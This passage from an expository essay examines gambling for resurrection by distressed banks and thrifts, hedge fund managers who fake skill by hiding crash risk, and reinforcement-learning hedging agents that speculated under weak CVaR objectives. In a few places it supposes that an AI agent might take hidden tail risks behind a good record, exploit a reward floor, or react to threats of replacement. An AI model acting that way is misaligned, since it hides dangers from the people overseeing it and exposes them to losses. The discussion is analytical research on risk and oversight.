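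These results are evidence against the idea that the recovered thrifts were simply gamblers who won. They do not show that insolvency made the other thrifts gamble, because the study has no healthy thrifts for comparison. Closures also affect some of the differences between the two groups. In June 1985, retail deposits funded 75% of assets at recovered thrifts and 54% at unrecovered ones, but the gap came mostly from thrifts that had already closed or merged. Among unrecovered thrifts still operating, the figure was 72%.

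Share prices give more direct evidence of the incentive. Brewer (1992) found that the shares of poorly capitalised thrifts rose as those thrifts took more risk with their assets. The option argument predicts this, but the finding does not show how many thrifts responded to the incentive.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from September 1983, when the regional body that supervised thrifts in part of the south-west moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department quit, which left two field agents to monitor almost 500 thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche used the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). They found that the thrifts that lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital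 and became more likely to fail. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), they report that thrifts elsewhere faced identical regulations, and that the additional risk-taking stopped after emergency examiners arrived two years later. Supervision had evidently been limiting risk. But the comparison does not separate thrifts close to insolvency from the district's other thrifts.

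### Distressed banks that became safer

Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, tested the theory on nearly every American commercial bank. They used quarterly reports from 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014, two periods that each include a crisis. To find distressed banks, they combined the ratio of equity (assets minus debts) to assets with a measure called the Z-score:

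Z = (average return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its returns would have to fall to wipe out its equity. A bank with an average return of zero, equity of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of 8. Ben-David and colleagues classed a bank as distressed when it was in the bottom tenth on both measures, which happened in 3–4% of quarterly observations. Distress raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by more than 20 percentage points, from an average of about 2%.

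They then compared each distressed bank's changes over the following year with those of other banks at the same time, allowing for differences in size, location and funding. The distressed banks did the opposite of what the theory predicts. In 1985–1994 their assets shrank by 8.3%, their loans by 8.9% and their deposits by 9.3%. They cut staff, closed branches and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. Dividends fell by about 26% in the first period and 31% in the second, and common stock rose by about 2% and 3% respectively.

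As a result, equity rose by about 0.8 percentage points of assets outside crises. That is a large change for banks whose equity averaged 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second, and which were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter. At that rate, a bank that started at 4.3% and did nothing would have about 3.2% after a year. In 2009–2011, equity rose by only about 0.3 points at distressed banks without government capital.

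The new equity is especially hard to explain as gambling, because part of its benefit goes to creditors and the insurer. Most of it came from parent companies, which may have had other business to protect.

These results would leave out banks that failed before the year ended, and those banks might have been the ones that gambled. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter and found a similar pattern. They also found that banks that later failed had generally been shrinking too. In 1985–1994, however, the banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived, which is one of the signs of gambling in the savings and loan story.

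An earlier version, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), concluded that none of the results fitted a gambling strategy. The 2020 version acknowledges that some distressed banks probably did gamble. An average can easily hide these banks. If nine in ten distressed banks shrink by 12% and the tenth grows by 25%, the average is still a decline of 8.3%.

The choice of banks also explains part of the conflict with the savings and loan evidence. The sample covers 1985–1994, which includes much of that crisis, but it consists of commercial banks, which had different and generally stricter supervisors. Most of the distressed banks in the sample probably still had some equity to lose, at least on paper, whereas hundreds of thrifts had none.

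### Gambling after share-price slumps

Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), in *On Risk, Leverage and Banks*, reached the opposite conclusion using data on listed American banks from 1993 to 2010. They measured risk by the standard deviation of a bank's return on assets over five quarters. Risk rose after a bank's share price fell, after its profits dropped and when it set aside more money for bad loans. The link with falling share prices became stronger at heavily indebted banks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen interpret these results as gambling for resurrection.

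Their measure cannot distinguish a new gamble from an old one that has just gone wrong. Suppose a bank earns 0.3% of its assets every quarter, except for one in which earlier loans go bad and it loses 1.7%. The standard deviation over five quarters is zero before the loss, about 0.9 percentage points while the loss is in the calculation, and zero again afterwards. If investors expected the loss, the share price would fall before it. The data would then look as if the fall in share price had led the bank to take more risk, although it had made no new bet.

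The same problem can produce the opposite result in the study by Ben-David and colleagues. They selected banks whose recent earnings had been unusually volatile and measured them again a year later, when a single bad quarter would have dropped out of the four-quarter calculation. They found that earnings volatility had fallen and that, in the first period, the Z-score had more than doubled. Some of that improvement would have happened even if the banks' holdings had not changed.

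Timing could therefore explain why two studies using similar measures disagree. One starts when the share price has fallen, often before the losses appear in the accounts, while the other starts when the accounts already look bad. The evidence on loans, dividends and new shares is less affected by this problem, because banks control these more directly than they control the volatility of their earnings. Ben-David and colleagues also compared each bank's balance-sheet changes in the second period with its own five-year average, and the shrinkage looked even larger.

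Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen give stronger evidence that banks close to insolvency have an incentive to take more risk than that they actually do so. Among the more indebted half of their banks, investors valued extra risk only when liabilities exceeded about 97% of assets. Greater risk was also associated with worse short-term credit ratings at highly indebted banks, as one would expect if shareholders gained at creditors' expense.

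At the distressed banks in the study by Ben-David and colleagues, liabilities averaged about 96% of assets in the first period and 94% in the second. If the 97% threshold applied to these banks, a typical one would still have had too much equity for its shareholders to gain from more risk. The comparison is rough because the threshold comes from listed banks and investors became more favourable to risk after Lehman's collapse.

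Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found no visible effect of deposit insurance on risk. They suggest that the threat of early FDIC intervention cancelled the incentive to take risks that insurance creates. But they compared deposits with other kinds of debt, so their measure treats uninsured deposits as insured.

### Bailouts and lottery-like shares

The American government's Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) bought shares in banks after the 2008 crash. More capital gives owners more to lose, but a rescue may lead them to expect another one. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared successful and unsuccessful applicants, accounting for local demand for credit. After receiving government assistance, banks made riskier loans and moved towards riskier securities.

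In *US government TARP bailout and bank lottery behavior*, Del Viva, Kasanen and colleagues (2021) looked for long shots by testing whether bank shares behaved like lottery tickets. Their sample ran from 1980 to 2014 and focused on the 22 largest banks in the Federal Reserve's first stress tests, according to *Risky business*, a summary from Esade, the business school of two of the researchers. After the bailout, lottery-like bank shares became riskier, and their chance of extreme gains grew relative to their chance of extreme losses.

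That shape fits the option argument, but share returns are indirect evidence of what a bank did. A guarantee that cuts off shareholders' losses makes their returns more lopsided even if the bank keeps the same loans. The bailout studies also concern banks that expected support, many of which were not close to insolvency. Among distressed banks, Ben-David and colleagues found that those with TARP money reduced earnings volatility more than those without it, but that the share of their loans behind on payments rose relative to the others. The result on late payments is closer to what Duchin and Sosyura found.

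The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 reduced the value of banks' long-term bonds and loans. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, found that banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges, the contracts that protected them against rising rates. This let them record profits but left them exposed if rates rose further.

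The work later became part of *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). That title drops the reference to gambling and points to another motive, protecting the value shown in the accounts. A banker might sell a hedge either to gamble or to protect that value. In a model by Varraso (2025), weak banks take less interest-rate risk to preserve their future business, even though deposit insurance gives them an incentive to take more.

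### What examiners find

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on banks' own accounts. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential examination records from 2000 to 2023 to study how supervisors change those accounts. Banks often revised their reports just after an examination, and these revisions could account for up to half of a failing bank's loss of capital over its last five years. Correia and colleagues write in a revised abstract that supervision helps to produce the "hard information" behind decisions to close banks.

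This is a problem for how Ben-David and colleagues define distress. A bank that hides its losses may report enough equity to stay out of the distressed group. Other banks may report very low equity because examiners have already forced them to, and those examiners are probably watching what the banks do next. The study could therefore miss some banks that were gambling and include many that supervisors were already restraining.

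Correia and colleagues studied the effects of stricter supervision using banks where federal and state examiners take turns. Federal examiners are usually tougher, and the rotation made it nearly random which banks they oversaw early in the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervision led banks to admit more losses and pay lower dividends. It raised their chance of failure during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%, and failing banks closed about a year sooner.

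Bank failures under stricter supervision also cost the FDIC less. Earlier closure may have prevented gambling, but Correia and colleagues list other possible reasons. The banks had kept more of their earnings, supervisors may have closed healthier ones, and better information may have made failed banks easier to sell. The study does not measure how much each contributed. It also found that stricter supervision reduced lending, which is a drawback of closing banks quickly.

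In *Failing Banks* (2025), the same three researchers describe American bank failures since 1863. Failing banks had growing losses and relied more and more on expensive funding from sources other than their usual depositors. This resembles the savings and loan pattern, but a bank may pay more for funding to replace departing depositors rather than to make a new bet. This finding is also compatible with falling deposit rates at the average distressed bank, because most distressed banks do not fail.

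On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the textbook one. Owners can gain from gambling when a bank has almost no equity, and some thrifts took large risks when supervision was weak, but most distressed commercial banks did not, at least according to what they reported. A bank could cut its visible risks while taking on a hidden tail risk that neither earnings volatility nor the Z-score would reveal before the loss. Ben-David and colleagues think this is unlikely for the average bank, because the risk would have to go undetected by several measures and by everyone doing business with the bank.

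### What holds a banker back

Ben-David and colleagues attribute the caution they found to several restraints, but they measured only the combined effect. An AI agent whose reward cannot fall below zero has the same kind of payoff as the shareholders in the table, but it might not face the same restraints.

A bank's *franchise value* is what its future profits are worth to its owners. Suppose a bank owes 105 and has assets of 106, so it is just solvent. Playing safe leaves shareholders with 1, while the earlier bet gives them 8 on average but closes the bank half the time. Playing safe is better for them if future profits are worth more than 14. But if the bank will certainly close unless the bet succeeds, shareholders can keep those profits only by winning, which makes gambling more attractive. An AI agent has a comparable stake only if its reward continues beyond the current task and a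 disaster would end it. Designers can arrange that in training, but an agent rewarded separately for each short task has no future reward to protect.

Managers can lose their jobs, their reputations and much of their savings if their bank fails, so they may be more cautious than shareholders would like. Ben-David and colleagues cite earlier research that found American banks controlled by shareholders took more risk than those controlled by managers. But when they compared listed banks with private ones, where managers are more likely to be in charge, they found little difference. A manager who expects to lose the job anyway may also gamble to keep it.

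An AI agent has no obvious counterpart to a career, personal savings or a professional reputation. Its developer may have a reputation to protect, but that affects the agent only through how the developer trains and controls it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a threat of replacement changes a language model's choices. An agent trained to maximise average reward also lacks the dislike of risk that makes many managers careful, unless its designers build one in.

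Lenders and uninsured depositors can withdraw their money if they think a bank is in trouble, and customers may stop dealing with it. People who give an AI agent money or access could likewise withdraw them, but they would have to notice the danger in time, which is difficult if the agent's record looks good until the disaster. An insurer can also charge more for greater risk. *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard* reports that firms with a stronger financial incentive to become or stay safer were more likely to do so. Designers could similarly penalize risk in an agent's reward if they could measure it.

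Of the ways to restrain banks close to insolvency, supervision has the closest counterpart for AI agents. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict banks as their capital runs low and to close them before they do much more damage. In the years just after the law passed, distressed banks rebuilt equity more than 50% faster than before, but that improvement had disappeared by 2005–2014. People or software overseeing an AI agent could limit the size of its bets, take away its permissions or stop it. Written limits may do little unless someone checks what the agent is doing, since the thrifts under the Dallas office had the same rules as thrifts elsewhere and took more risk once their examiners had gone.

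## Investment managers whose steady returns hide a rare disaster

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool whose manager can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade options. Many managers disclose only audited gains and losses, according to *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008), whereas bank examiners can inspect a bank's loans. The paper reports that managers typically charge 1–2% of assets a year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Under these terms, managers earn high fees from a strategy that produces good returns for years before a disaster.

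### Selling insurance against crashes

Investors buy put options on stock indices as insurance against a crash. A put lets its buyer sell at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. Suppose an index stands at 100 and a fund sells a three-month put with a strike of 93 for a premium of 1. If the index ends at 93 or higher, the fund keeps the premium and owes nothing. If it ends at 70, the fund owes 23 and loses 22 overall, which is five and a half years of premiums.

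In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) calculated how an imaginary fund using this strategy would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund, Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million. Each month it sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strikes about 7% below the index and expiring within three months. The table compares the fund with the index. The Sharpe ratio, a common way to rank funds, is a fund's average return minus that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

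| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's worst spell came in 1998. It lost 18% in August, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and another 16% in September. It gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%, which might have convinced investors that it could survive a crisis.

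The fund would not have survived a repeat of October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth in one day. In its first trade, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 and collected about $1.1 million. Each contract covered 100 units of the index. If the index had been 20% lower when the options expired, the fund would have owed $11.6 million, more than its capital and the premiums combined. Lo's record starts in 1992, so it contains no crash of that size.

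Anyone who saw the fund's holdings would recognise this strategy, but a manager can get much the same payoff without selling options. Lo's second imaginary fund trades ordinary shares, buying as the price falls and selling as it rises. It follows a rule called delta hedging, which here copies the payoff from selling a two-year put with a strike of $25. In one week a share fell from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013 with borrowed money. Because the holding grows as the price falls, losses accelerate in a crash. The purchase looks like a bet that the price will recover, and an investor who received weekly lists of 500 such positions would have trouble noticing the danger.

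### A record that an unskilled manager can copy

An earlier version of *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007), uses a simpler bet to show how easily a manager can fake skill. Suppose a manager with no skill has a fund of 100 and wants to beat a safe asset by 10% this year. The manager sells 110 options, each of which pays 1 if an event with a probability of 1 in 11 occurs. Selling them at the fair price of 1/11 each brings in 10, so the fund has 110 and can pay every buyer. There is a 10 in 11 chance that the event does not occur and the fund beats the safe asset by 10%. If the event does occur, the buyers take the 110 and the investors lose everything they put in.

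The average result is still 100, so the bet costs investors nothing on average before fees. In general, a fair bet that raises the fund by a fraction r when it succeeds must fail with probability r/(1 + r). The chance of T successes in a row is therefore 1/(1 + r)^T.

| Yearly excess return copied | No failure in 5 years | No failure in 10 years | No failure in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
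| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports do not help investors detect the hidden risk. A manager who has to report daily can make a tiny bet each day, and the chance of earning 10% a year for five years without a failure is still 62%.

A clean record is weak evidence of skill. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) imagine an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or a mimic. The skilled manager would beat the market by 8% every year. Each clean year multiplies the odds of skill by only 1.08, so the probability of skill is 68% after ten years and takes about 38 years to reach 95%.

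Even odds that a manager is skilled may be a generous starting point. *The fair reward problem* (2019) cites an estimate by Barras and colleagues that only 0.6% of funds were skilled. If an investor started from that figure and every unskilled manager was copying the 8% record, the investor would need about 105 years of returns to be 95% confident that a manager was skilled.

Estimating the risk of disaster directly takes even longer. Lo calculated that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate a 5% annual probability of disaster with a standard error of one percentage point. A developer can run an AI agent many times instead of waiting, but that helps only if some runs include the conditions that cause the disaster.

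Choosing the best record from a group makes luck look even more like skill. Lo considered funds whose true Sharpe ratio was zero and whose measured ratios followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of five such funds had a measured ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 had 2.04. Most hedge fund databases also dropped funds that had closed, so a mimic's failure could disappear from the data.

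### Fees and penalties

Foster and Young prove that if a fee contract never charges managers for poor results, unskilled managers can exploit it by mimicking skilled ones. Measured by expected fees divided by the fund's expected final value, a mimic can do at least as well as a skilled manager who is certain to succeed. For example, if the skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, a mimic has a 74% chance of producing the same record. The mimic's expected fees are therefore at least 74% of the skilled manager's, while the mimic's fund has 74% of the expected final value of the skilled manager's.

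The proof assumes that managers can sell the necessary options at a fair price, that investors do not withdraw early and that fees depend only on returns. The benchmark can be a safe asset or a traded one, such as a stock index, whose returns are continuously distributed with a finite, positive average. Managers do not need to borrow money. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) points out that the proof also assumes investors cannot observe the managers' strategies.

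Mimicry can be lucrative. In one of Foster and Young's examples, a manager runs a $100 million fund that has a 10% chance of failing each year, and charges 2% of assets plus 20% of excess returns. Over five years, the manager's expected fees exceed $19 million, and the fund has a 59% chance of not failing.

Foster and Young conclude that any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose managers must post a deposit of 20, which earns only the safe return and which they lose if they fail, and suppose they care only about their average earnings. A skilled manager who could have earned an extra 10% on that money gives up 2, so running the fund is worthwhile only for a fee above 2. An unskilled mimic collects the fee ten times in eleven and loses the deposit once in eleven, so the mimic also breaks even at a fee of 2. Changing the deposit changes both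 break-even fees by the same amount.

In this model, making managers put their own money in the fund does not solve the problem either, because a fair bet costs them nothing on average. Real managers usually dislike risk, which may be why mutual fund managers who owned more of their own funds shifted risk less. The final version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), adds that postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses will not end the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

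Noe and Young allow an exception for severe personal penalties. The threat of prison, unlike a deposit, does not tie up money that a skilled manager could invest. A large negative reward for an AI agent doesn't either, so Foster and Young's argument against deposits does not apply to it. But training still has to include the disaster for the agent to receive that reward.

In theory, a contest between managers can also let deposits keep mimics out without deterring skilled managers. *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) proposes pooling the deposits and dividing them according to performance. Suppose a skilled manager earns 5% for certain, a mimic earns 5% with probability 20/21 and otherwise loses everything, and each receives a fee of about 1. With a deposit of 30, the skilled manager gives up 1.50 of investment income and the mimic loses 1.43 on average.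 Both amounts exceed the fee, so neither takes part. If a failed manager's deposit goes to a successful rival, the skilled manager gets back 1.43 on average and takes part, while the mimic still stays out.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that this kind of scheme can screen out all but the best managers in a single period, provided that managers care only about average earnings and no investment can more than double. They present it as a theoretical possibility, not a policy recommendation. The deposits might be impractically large. In this example, with a fee of 1% of assets, each manager would have to deposit more than 21% of the money they manage.

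### How managers can manipulate performance scores

The Sharpe ratio divides by volatility, so unusually large gains can lower it. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knew which half of an industry's companies would do better over the next year. Buying those companies and betting against the rest would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, with an average gain of about 64% in a typical industry. But the gains varied so much that the Sharpe ratio for utilities was only about 2.5, not far above the 1.94 of Lo's option seller.

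A manager can therefore raise the ratio by selling the chance of very large gains. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the best way to do this when managers can trade on every possible market outcome. If an outcome has probability p, and the price of insurance against it implies a probability of q, the fund's excess return in that outcome should be

m + γ(1 − q/p)

where m is the fund's average excess return and γ is a positive constant. Insurance against a crash usually costs more than it pays out on average, so q is larger than p for a crash and the formula calls for a large loss. In a boom, q is usually smaller than p, but the return can never exceed m + γ. A manager can approximate this payoff by selling puts, which brings in premiums in exchange for crash losses, and selling calls, which does the same in exchange for the largest gains. The ratio can also improve if the manager borrows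 more to invest after a poor start.

The same four researchers proposed a score that resists these tricks in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, which they first circulated in 2002 and published in 2007. The formula is

Θ = [1/((1 − ρ)Δt)] × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ))

where r is the fund's return in each period, f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The result is the steady yearly excess return that this investor would consider as good as the fund's actual record. Large losses count heavily, and because the formula evaluates each period's return separately before averaging, a manager gains nothing by adjusting risk to earlier results.

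Suppose a fund beats the safe asset by 1% in 59 months and trails it by 50% in the remaining one. Its average monthly excess return is still positive, at 0.15%, and its annual Sharpe ratio is slightly above zero. But with ρ set at 3, Θ is about −18% a year. If all 60 months had been good, Θ would have been about +12%, the same as for a fund that earned its 1% a month through skill.

The measure is manipulation-proof in the sense that a manager without special information cannot expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark. But a strategy that lowers the expected score can still produce a high score most of the time. If the loss in this example has a 1 in 60 chance of occurring each month, the fund has an 82% chance of avoiding it for a year. If it does, its Θ for that year would be higher than that of an honest fund that beat the safe asset by 0.5% every month.

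### Competition and investors' weak incentives

A ranking can reward a hidden tail strategy even if nobody knows how the top managers earned their returns. Suppose ten of twenty unskilled managers make Foster and Young's 10% bet and the rest match the benchmark. In a typical year, managers who made the bet will run about nine of the top ten funds. Rajan gave the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default and collects premiums that add no visible volatility until the borrower defaults.

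Rajan also argued that herding and hiding tail risk can reinforce each other during a boom in asset prices. A risk that many managers share can be hard to detect. Lo modelled two funds whose returns are normally unrelated but which suffer the same shock with probability 1 in 1,000. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own returns, the correlation between the two funds' returns is below 1% overall but about 91% when the shock occurs.

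Rajan thought investors' private interest was sometimes too weak to stop managers from taking these risks. Existing investors benefit when strong short-term returns attract new clients, because the fund's average costs fall. After a collective crash, a manager can blame the market and find another job. At the conference where Rajan presented his argument, the Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which relied heavily on private interest (Kohn 2005, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*).

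### How many real funds do this?

Researchers have found option-like returns in many hedge funds, but they have not established how many managers use them to fake skill. Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many stock-oriented funds had payoffs like a put seller's. They add that this does not prove intent. Goetzmann and colleagues cite similar evidence on merger arbitrage, a strategy that typically earns a small profit if a takeover goes through and loses much more if it collapses.

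Lo found the same lopsidedness in hedge fund indices from the late 1990s. An index of funds that bought emerging-market shares tended to rise by only 0.16% when the S&P 500 rose by 1%, but to fall by 1.49% when the S&P 500 fell by 1%. An investor who looked only at months when the S&P 500 rose would have thought these funds had little connection to the American market.

Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed in 1998 to have the industry's highest Sharpe ratio. It had apparently sold puts on American stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million. According to a newspaper account quoted in the paper, museum officials recalled being promised profits of 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if stocks fell by more than 30%.

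Selling insurance is not misconduct in itself. As Lo notes, reinsurers take on catastrophe risk knowing the possible losses and hold reserves to cover them. Returns that resemble a put seller's could come from an honest manager whose clients accept the risk, a manager who mistakes the premiums for skill, or one who deliberately hides the risk. The evidence shows that this payoff was common enough to matter, but not which explanation was most common.

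### What investors can check

The case against these managers is weaker if investors can see more than past returns. Investors can ask to see holdings, limit borrowing or forbid options. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig and Farnsworth find that trading restrictions are essential to performance pay, because without them a manager can use trades to undo the incentives the pay creates. A ban on options would stop Capital Decimation Partners but not Lo's second fund. Stopping that fund would also require a limit on borrowing or a test of how its trades would perform in a crash.

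Managers may also limit risk to protect their future fees, much as a bank's owners may do to protect its future profits. *The economics of hedge funds* models a manager who would otherwise be indifferent to risk but borrows less after losses to keep the fund open. But that manager's strategy really does earn excess returns. A mimic has less to protect and could try to start again with a new fund.

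Formal risk checks seem to help. Cassar and Gerakos found that hedge funds using formal risk models did significantly better in the worst months of 2008. Funds that used stress tests and value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio will exceed only with a small stated probability, also predicted their performance in a falling market more accurately. However, more careful managers may have been more likely to adopt these methods. Value at risk can also miss a rare disaster. The tail policy in the opening section loses 100 with a probability of 1%, so a calculation that ignores the worst 5% of outcomes would show no loss.

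Motivating someone to look for rare dangers is also expensive. Noe and Young consider a scientist whose hard work costs £10,000 in effort and has a 1% chance of producing an invention. A £1 million bonus for success is just enough to motivate the scientist, and it costs the firm £10,000 on average. Now suppose a risk manager's work takes the same effort and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening. If the firm can observe only whether the disaster occurs, it again needs a £1 million bonus, because the work changes the outcome only 1% of the time. But the firm pays this bonus every year that the risk manager does the job, so Noe and Young expect some firms to skimp on monitoring.

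## Reinforcement-learning agents that hedge options

Training can lead an agent to accept tail risk even when it isn't competing with rivals or trying to impress clients. In *reinforcement learning*, a program chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to raise that reward. Researchers in finance use this method to train agents that protect a bank against losses on options it has sold. In one experiment, some of these agents stopped hedging and speculated instead, because their objective gave too little weight to large losses.

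### How an agent learns to hedge

Suppose a bank sells a call option for 3.16 when a stock index is at 100. The option lets its buyer purchase the index at 100 in three months, so if the index is at 110 by then, the bank owes 10. *Hedging* means holding other assets whose gains offset such a loss. In delta hedging, the standard method, the bank holds a number of index shares equal to the option's *delta*, the amount by which the option's price rises when the index rises by 1. Delta starts at about one half, and the bank buys more shares as the index rises and sells them as it falls. Lo's second imaginary fund did the reverse, which gave it the risk of an option seller.

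Delta hedging works perfectly only under ideal conditions, including constant trading at no cost. In 2019, Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood proposed *deep hedging*, in which a neural network sets the number of shares to hold at each step. Developers run the network on many simulated price paths and adjust it to reduce the risk of the *hedging error*, which is the amount the bank finally owes minus the value of its hedging portfolio. They have to choose a measure of risk before training starts, and Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) found in *Distributional Deep Hedging* that each measure leads to a different hedge.

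### Value at risk and CVaR

Let L be the loss, with a gain counted as a negative loss, and let α be a confidence level such as 95%. *Value at risk* is

VaR_α = the smallest c for which P(L ≤ c) ≥ α

At the 95% level, losses exceed this figure at most 5% of the time. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = VaR_α + E[max(L − VaR_α, 0)] / (1 − α)

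where E means the average over all outcomes. For example, suppose a bet gains 2 with probability 95% and loses 10 with probability 5%. Its value at risk at the 95% level is −2, which looks like a safe gain. Its CVaR depends heavily on the level.

| CVaR level | Outcomes included | Average result of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | worst 99% | gain of 1.39 |
| 50% | worst 50% | gain of 0.80 |
| 85% | worst 15% | loss of 2.00 |
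| 95% | worst 5% | loss of 10.00 |

An agent trained at any CVaR level below 70% would take this bet, and one trained above 70% would refuse it. At the 1% level, CVaR is almost the plain average, so frequent small gains outweigh the rare loss. At 95%, CVaR excludes the ordinary gains and gives each of the worst outcomes about 20 times the weight it has at 1%.

CVaR also doubles when the bet doubles. If the bet improves an agent's objective, the agent therefore has an incentive to make it as large as its limits allow.

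### Agents that stopped hedging

In *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier, Godin and Pérez Mendoza tested the effect of the CVaR level. They simulated a stock market using a model fitted to daily S&P 500 returns from 2016 to 2020, in which volatility changes over time and rises more after price falls than after gains. The agents hedged the option in the example above over its 63 trading days. They could change their holdings daily and borrow up to 100, the starting price of the index. Each agent trained on 400,000 simulated paths to minimise CVaR at one of eight levels from 1% to 95%, and the researchers tested it on 100,000 new ones.

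To isolate any speculation, they subtracted the standard delta hedge from each agent's position, leaving the extra trades the agent made. The table gives the results for five of the eight levels. R² is the share of the variation in an agent's positions explained by a linear fit to the delta hedge.

| CVaR level in training | R² | Average profit from extra trades | CVaR of extra trades |
|---|---|---|---|
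| 1% | 0.003 | 1.37 | −1.31 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 1.37 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| 85% | 0.773 | −0.04 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 0.808 | −0.37 | 2.12 |

At levels of 50% and below, the agents' positions were almost unrelated to the option they were supposed to hedge. Their extra trades earned an average of 1.37, or 43% of the option's price, but had a very fat left tail, so extreme losses were possible. At 85% and above, the agents stayed close to the delta hedge and improved on it. The agent trained at 95% reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes by about 4%. The behavior changed somewhere between 50% and 85%, where the researchers tested no agents.

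A negative figure in the last column means that the extra trades count as less risky than not trading. The researchers call such trades a *statistical arbitrage*, although unlike an ordinary arbitrage they can lose a great deal. The agent trained at 50% makes trades that just miss this definition but earn the same average profit.

The agents probably profited by borrowing money to buy more of the index, which rose by about 15% a year on average in the simulation, while borrowing cost 2.66%. The limit allowed an agent to start with about 1.03 shares, roughly twice the delta hedge. Agents trained at 1% and at 50% earned almost identical profits, as would be expected if they all bought as much as they could. An agent that always held the maximum would also barely respond to changes in delta, which would explain the R² near zero.

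These agents' speculation was profitable on average, and they did not misjudge that average. The tail policy in the opening section, by contrast, earns much less than the safe one, and an agent trained on CVaR at any level would reject it if its training included enough disasters. The experiment therefore shows that an objective can make an agent accept a fat tail in exchange for a higher average, even without competition. This is a different problem from rewarding an agent for beating a rival.

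### A hedge plus a bet

Earlier theory had predicted this kind of speculation. Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024) studied a complete market, where trading can reproduce an option's payoff exactly. If an agent makes the standard hedge plus some extra trades, the hedge cancels the option and leaves only the profit or loss on the extra trades. To minimise the risk of the hedging error, the agent therefore has to find the extra trades with the best risk score. If any score better than making no extra trades, the agent will make them, whatever option it is hedging.

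Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, had derived a similar split for a different measure of risk. They warned that an agent trained on a decade of rising share prices could learn that buying shares and selling puts is a winning strategy, much as an investor might conclude from Capital Decimation Partners' record. To prevent this, they reweight the simulated paths until no trade has an average profit greater than its cost, so an agent trained on them has nothing to gain from speculation.

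One test slightly changed the probabilities of the simulated paths in a way that hurt the original agent's strategy. The original agent's results became much worse, while the agent trained on reweighted paths had almost the same results as before. The comparison favours the retrained agent by design, but it shows how much the original agent depended on past returns continuing.

François and his co-authors doubt that this remedy is enough, because the agent trained at 50% speculated without meeting their definition of statistical arbitrage. That objection seems too strong, because Buehler and colleagues remove every trade with a positive average profit, including the borrowing and buying that probably earned that agent its 1.37.

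An agent can also neglect its hedge to save money. Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, notes that a policy that hardly hedges can look best on cost alone. Sakuma therefore chooses the cheapest policy whose CVaR stays within a fixed limit. Under the strictest limit, this method chose traditional rules in two of three simulated markets and a trained agent in the third, where trading was most expensive.

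### Doubling up after losses

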